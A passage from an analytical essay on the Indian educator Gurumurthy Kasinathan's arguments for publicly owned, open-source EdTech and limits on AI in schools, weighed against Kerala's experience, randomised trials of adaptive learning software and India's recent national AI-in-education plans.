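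Two of his articles for the Deccan Herald newspaper probably date from earlier, between 2013 and 2017, judging by their place in a list of his work. One is about school rankings based on the SSLC, the public examination at the end of class 10. According to IT for Change, he thought the rankings caused undue stress and led to multiple preparatory examinations, and he suggested alternatives. In the other, he objected to companies "adopting" government schools under their social responsibility programmes, arguing that the promise of efficiency and better buildings hid a change in the nature of public schooling.

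Kasinathan's own organisation has since depended partly on corporate money, including funding from Cognizant, whose volunteers also recorded audio stories for TIEE and helped at science camps and on field trips. This differs from a company "adopting" a school, because TIEE's staff taught alongside government teachers and left them in charge of their classes. But Cognizant did some of what an adopting company does by paying for a programme and sending its employees into schools, so his objection to adoption makes most sense as one about who controls the school.

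Another 2023 article under his name is about workshops like the ones his team runs. It describes women teachers growing restless towards the end, clutching their handbags and glancing at the time, because many have to go home and cook. This may help explain why most participants in his 2017 study were men.

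## His case for publicly owned EdTech and limits on AI, 2019 to 2026

While his team ran these programmes, Kasinathan also wrote about what AI might do to schools. In 2019 he was fairly hopeful about the technology but distrusted the companies that sold it. By 2024 he thought AI was deepening a crisis in education and that schools needed to own the technology they used.

### The papers of 2019 and 2020

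In *Exploring AI in Indian school education* (March 2019), Kasinathan and his colleague Yogesh K S compared education with health care. A hospital can record its patients' illnesses, treatments and recoveries, and software can then suggest a treatment for the next patient. The two thought schools could do something similar with pupils' misconceptions, the lessons they received and their later test results. Their Indian example was Mindspark, a program from the company Educational Initiatives. It moves a pupil who can add two-digit numbers on to sums with carrying, and gives one who makes mistakes more practice or easier sums.

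The comparison with medicine is limited because people disagree about what education is for, whereas doctors and patients mostly agree on what recovery is. Kasinathan and Yogesh partly recognized this problem. They wrote that education sometimes has to question dominant beliefs, and a program trained on past records will tend to repeat them.

In *Making AI Work for Indian Education*, the longer paper he wrote that summer, Kasinathan (2019) worried most about bias. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung published the paper in 2020. The government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, had suggested that AI could predict which pupils needed help to stay in school or should go into vocational training. Kasinathan feared that such a system would send children from poor and low-caste families towards the badly paid work their parents did. He and Yogesh had pointed out in the earlier paper that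 caste is already used to predict children's futures in this way, for example that a potter's son will be a potter.

His examples of biased software came from criminal justice, credit scoring and insurance, some of them in the United States. He had none from Indian schools, where he thought there was hardly any digital data on pupils yet, so his fear of bias there was reasonable but unproven.

A representative of Educational Initiatives told Kasinathan that the company owned the pupil data Mindspark collected. Karnataka's education department had hired a private firm to digitise pupils' records, then cancelled the agreement after parents protested. Kasinathan wanted the school, teachers and parents to own pupils' data together. The school would look after it and share only anonymous totals with outsiders.

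He also became stricter about the code. In March 2019, he and Yogesh were willing to accept a confidential audit by a specialised agency, and they noted that publishing an algorithm could make misuse easier. By August, he wanted developers to publish their algorithms as open source. In 2024, he wrote that schools should use only open-source ones.

### Ownership and platformization

The fullest version of his argument is a 2024 article for the *Southern African Review of Education*. Kasinathan (2024), in *The Pandemic and the Platformization of Education*, reasons roughly as follows:

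1. Whoever owns a digital tool controls what teachers can do with it.
2. Proprietary tools create vendor lock-in, because only the supplier can maintain or change them.
3. Platforms tend towards monopoly, and then set the terms for teachers and students.
4. Education is a universal right, so access to its tools should not depend on what companies can sell at a profit.

He concludes that public schools need public EdTech.

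He bases the first premise on a contrast between software and older tools. A school owns its blackboards and textbooks, but it usually only has permission to use a program, even one that costs nothing. The supplier can change the terms or withdraw it. His example of lock-in is Windows XP. When Microsoft stopped supporting it, institutions whose computers were too old to run later versions had to buy new ones.

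Kasinathan uses the word "platformization" to describe a company's platform coming to stand between teachers and students. A platform becomes more useful as more people join, so the biggest one attracts still more users. He compares the result to Uber. Drivers can accept or refuse a trip, but Uber sets the fare, chooses the passenger and often dictates the route, and driver and passenger have no relationship outside the app. He expects teachers on a mature platform to become content suppliers in the same way. Those who mainly pass on information could lose their jobs once the platform has enough recorded lessons, and those who teach live online would have little bargaining power.

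This describes online tutoring much better than government schools. A government teacher has a salary and sees the same children every day, and no app can assign her class to someone else. The more realistic danger is that the state contracts with a platform, which then decides what she teaches. Kasinathan's example is Andhra Pradesh, which agreed in 2023 to distribute material from the tutoring company BYJU'S in its schools.

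An Indian tribunal opened insolvency proceedings against the parent company of BYJU'S in July 2024, a month before the article appeared. The case supports his warning that a school can suddenly lose a supplier it depends on, but it gives less support to his argument about monopoly, because BYJU'S was evidently not on its way to a secure one.

Kasinathan sorts EdTech into four types by who pays for it and who owns the result:

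| Type | Who pays | Who owns it | Public EdTech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or publicly aided open technology | Government | The public | Yes |
| Private not-for-profit open technology | Non-profit organisations | The public | Yes |
| Commercial open technology | Companies | The public | Yes |
| Proprietary technology | Mostly companies | Mostly companies | No |

"Public" here refers to a program's licence rather than to state involvement. A company can charge for installing and supporting an openly licensed program, and the program still counts as public EdTech because the school can take it to another provider. A closed program does not count, even if a public institution uses it.

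He concedes that FOSS can be "educationally useless or even harmful", just as proprietary software can. In his view, an open licence lets teachers find out what works but does not guarantee that anything will. It also does little to stop central control, since a ministry could run an open program on its own servers and collect every child's answers. Kasinathan therefore wants federated systems, in which schools and districts keep most control and the centre sets only minimal guidelines. In his statement for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, he went further and proposed platform cooperatives of teachers, students and parents.

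His economic argument is weakest on maintenance. Copying software costs almost nothing, as he says, but someone has to fix it, translate it and keep it secure. A school system with no programmers gains little from the right to repair an abandoned program.

### Two rules for AI

In *Digital Technologies for Equitable Quality Education* (July 2025), Kasinathan and his colleague Susan Sreemala turn these ideas into proposed rules for AI. The journal credits Kasinathan as the paper's author and Sreemala with editorial support. They propose that no technology should come between teacher and learner, and that governments should test AI products as strictly as drugs. They also want vendors kept out of EdTech policy, and a public forum led by educators to debate every new programme before it starts.

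They accept the use of AI only to suggest varied content and teaching strategies to teachers. If a class keeps confusing area and perimeter, for example, the teacher could ask for five activities, throw out the two that need materials the school lacks, and adapt one of the others. The pupils might never see the software. Kasinathan had recommended this use in 2019, and in 2024 he added that AI could look for patterns in pupils' errors, as long as teachers decided its role.

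The rule about teacher and learner is hard to apply literally. Children work directly with the software in Kerala's E-Language Lab, which he praises, and his own team's AI tool assessed children's speech. He presumably accepts both because a teacher chooses the activity and sees the result, in which case the rule is about who is in charge. That rule is more sensible, but it would also permit much of the software he criticises.

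The comparison with drugs sets a high standard of evidence. In August 2026 The Week reported on a pilot by the company AI Ready School, in which 20 pupils in Dehradun spent three days learning about health and microbes with AI. Their average score rose from 49 to 70 percent. The article mentions no control group, and three days of lessons on microbes should raise scores on a microbes test even without AI. No drug regulator would accept this as evidence. The company plans a study in 100 schools. The programmes of Kasinathan's own organisation, including its AI tool for English, mostly would not meet the standard either.

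Kasinathan's proposal also differs from drug regulation because it would require AI products to be open source as well as pass trials. Drug regulators let companies sell patented medicines once trials show that they are safe and effective. A trial can show whether children learn more, but it can't determine who should own their data, so he needs a separate argument for openness.

### Kerala as the main evidence

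Kasinathan relies mostly on Kerala to show that public EdTech can work. The state's school technology body, KITE, has state, district and sub-district offices staffed by teachers. They maintain the schools' computers, train other teachers through Moodle, keep collections of open educational resources and run school websites and records. Teachers also wrote the material for the E-Language Lab, starting from openly licensed stories. Kasinathan says no private vendor supplies educational software or content. He has worked with KITE on research, so he is not a neutral observer.

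During the pandemic, KITE broadcast lessons called First Bell on its television channel and helped teachers hold online classes. It also found families without devices and arranged donations. Kasinathan cites a UNICEF survey in six Indian states in which more than two-thirds of parents thought their children had fallen behind. In Kerala, by contrast, about 70 percent thought their children were progressing as well as they would have in school, or better. More than 90 percent said their children were speaking with their teachers.

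Parents can probably report fairly well whether a teacher has been in touch, but they would find it much harder to judge how much their child would have learned in a school that was closed. Parents who see lessons on television every morning may also feel reassured, however much their child is learning. Kasinathan gives no test scores. He cites the Kerala figure from a different report, and the wording suggests that the two groups of parents may not have answered the same question.

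Even if Kerala's children lost less learning, public EdTech may not be the reason. The state's other advantages, which Kasinathan listed in 2009, would also have helped families during a school closure. He leaves these out in 2024, though he admits that online classes missed children in remote and tribal areas. First Bell is also a poor example of his model, because television sends the same content to every child, which is the one-way delivery he objects to elsewhere, and the broadcasts did not depend on open licences.

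Kerala's experience supports a narrower claim, that a state can build and run its own school technology on a large scale for two decades without handing the teaching to companies. This is a good answer to officials who think only the private sector can do it, but it does not show that a state with fewer trained teachers could do the same, or that pupils learn more as a result.

Public control also does not settle whether a particular tool is worth using. When Kerala's education department started training teachers to use AI tools, the blogger Santhosh Thottingal asked in *Concerns on using AI in classrooms* which specific problems the AI was supposed to solve.

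### Can software teach?

Kasinathan wrote in 2024 that no AI can match a capable and caring teacher, because algorithms only process the past to make predictions. He quoted the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who said in 2011 that attempts to use technology in place of capable instruction were "bound to fail". Several large Indian trials have since tested a similar claim.

The most useful study is a trial of Mindspark in 80 government schools in Rajasthan from 2017 to 2020. Muralidharan and Singh (2025) report in *Adapting for scale* that the average grade 8 pupil was working at a grade 4 level in mathematics, and that pupils in that grade ranged from a grade 2 to a grade 8 level. Half of the schools replaced between a quarter and a half of their weekly mathematics and Hindi lessons with Mindspark. Teachers went with pupils to the computer lab to answer questions and keep order, and an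 assistant looked after the machines.

After 18 months, pupils in these schools were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in Hindi. A gain of 0.22 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The other schools' pupils had gained 0.47 in mathematics over the same period, so Mindspark increased the gain by almost half. Scores on the schools' own exams did not improve, probably because those exams were far above many pupils' level.

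Kasinathan criticised the state of Andhra Pradesh for its agreement with BYJU'S. The state also uses adaptive software from another company, ConveGenius.AI. The economist Michael Kremer led a trial of the software there from 2023 to 2025, with 14,000 pupils in 120 schools. According to the magazine EducationWorld, pupils who used it learned about 2.3 times as much as those who did not.

A third trial, in Uttar Pradesh, supports Kasinathan's case better. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, a free website with lessons and exercises, but 24 of them also got a member of staff whose only job was to make sure pupils used it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, found that weekly use rose from 7 minutes to 47, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. Agarwal works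 for Khan Academy, but the result does not favour the website alone, since pupils barely used it without the extra staff. In Rajasthan, too, pupils spent less time on Mindspark and gained less once several schools had to share one assistant.

These trials are strong evidence that software can do part of a teacher's job. In Rajasthan, it took over a large share of the lessons and pupils learned more. The trials also suggest that children need an adult to organise their work and keep them doing it, though in Uttar Pradesh that adult was not a teacher. Replacing lessons with software can do harm if it is badly planned. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier Indian trial in which pupils did much worse when computer lessons replaced their normal ones.

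None of these products is a conversational tutor of the kind current AI models make possible. There is less evidence on those, but *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that compared one directly with people. It assigned 165 pupils in five British schools to text chats with either human tutors or a Google model whose drafts human tutors checked. Pupils with the model's help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7 percent for those with human tutors alone. However, the trial was small, the companies that made the products ran it, and a tutor in a chat window has less to offer than a teacher who has known a child all year.

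Current models can explain any topic in the school syllabus at several levels, in many languages and at any hour. So Kasinathan's claim that algorithms can never equal the depth and variety of human responses looks wrong, at least for explaining a subject. His point about encouragement and care is stronger. But even a capable and caring teacher can't give each child the right lesson in a class where pupils are six grades apart, so the fair comparison is between AI and what the child would otherwise get.

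The Indian products with the best evidence belong to companies, which is awkward for his case. In 2019 Kasinathan and Yogesh cited an earlier Mindspark trial, but only for the amount of data the company held. They did not mention that pupils had gained more than a third of a standard deviation in mathematics in under five months. By 2024-25 Mindspark was in over 2,200 government schools, according to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*. However, none of the trials compared open software with proprietary software, and an open program that taught in the same way might do just as well. The trials weaken his case against letting software teach children but barely affect his case about ownership.

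### China's rules and India's plans

Kasinathan cites China as a model for regulation, writing that it banned for-profit EdTech, required open algorithms and restricted platforms' control over data. His source is a July 2021 EdSurge article about online tutoring, and he describes the rules too broadly. That month's "double reduction" policy covered tutoring in school subjects for children in the compulsory grades. It required companies offering such tutoring to register as non-profits and barred them from raising money on the stock market. Companies could still profit from art and sports classes, adult courses, and devices or software for schools. China's separate rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require companies to explain the basic principles of their algorithms, and some companies to file details with the state, but do not require companies to publish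 their code.

In October 2025, by contrast, India's education ministry announced that all schools would teach AI and computational thinking from Class 3 in the 2026-27 school year. The journalist Kaveree Bamzai reports that a committee under Karthik Raman, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, is developing the curriculum. For Classes 9 to 12, NCERT released a 20-hour module in October 2026 that covers how AI works, its limits, ethics and data privacy, according to Rediff's *NCERT Launches New AI & CT Module For High School Students* (2026).

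This is partly what Kasinathan asked for in 2019, when he wanted secondary schools and universities to teach the social effects of AI as well as the technology, but he did not ask for it in Class 3. The need is certainly greater now. Nearly half of private-school pupils in Delhi use AI tools several times a week, according to Digital Watch's *AI 2.0 Reimagining Indian education system* (2026). Much of that use probably happens at home, where no rule about teachers and learners can apply.

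Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, is more relevant to the question of ownership. It will build a shared national set of AI tools for schools and startups, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Bets on Digital Public Infrastructure Model for Education AI*. V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, has compared India's plans for AI in education to UPI, India's instant bank payment system, according to Outlook Business' *India to Unveil AI-in-Education Blueprint, Says V. Kamakoti*. Kasinathan had also praised UPI as a public platform that lets people send money for free.

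UPI may be a poor precedent for what he wants. It is a shared system, but most people use it through private apps, and PhonePe and Google Pay have handled most of the payments. A national AI system for schools could turn out the same way, with public infrastructure that teachers and pupils reach through a few companies. At the Ministry of Education's Bharat Bodhan AI Conclave in February 2026, Kamakoti called for scale, coordination and interoperability, according to the ministry. Interoperable programs can exchange data and still be closed. By Kasinathan's standards, it matters more whether a state could copy and change the code, and whether schools would control the data.

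Kasinathan does not seem to have commented publicly on Bodhan AI or the Class 3 curriculum. He has had a more direct say in Karnataka, where he served on the state education policy commission's curriculum task force.
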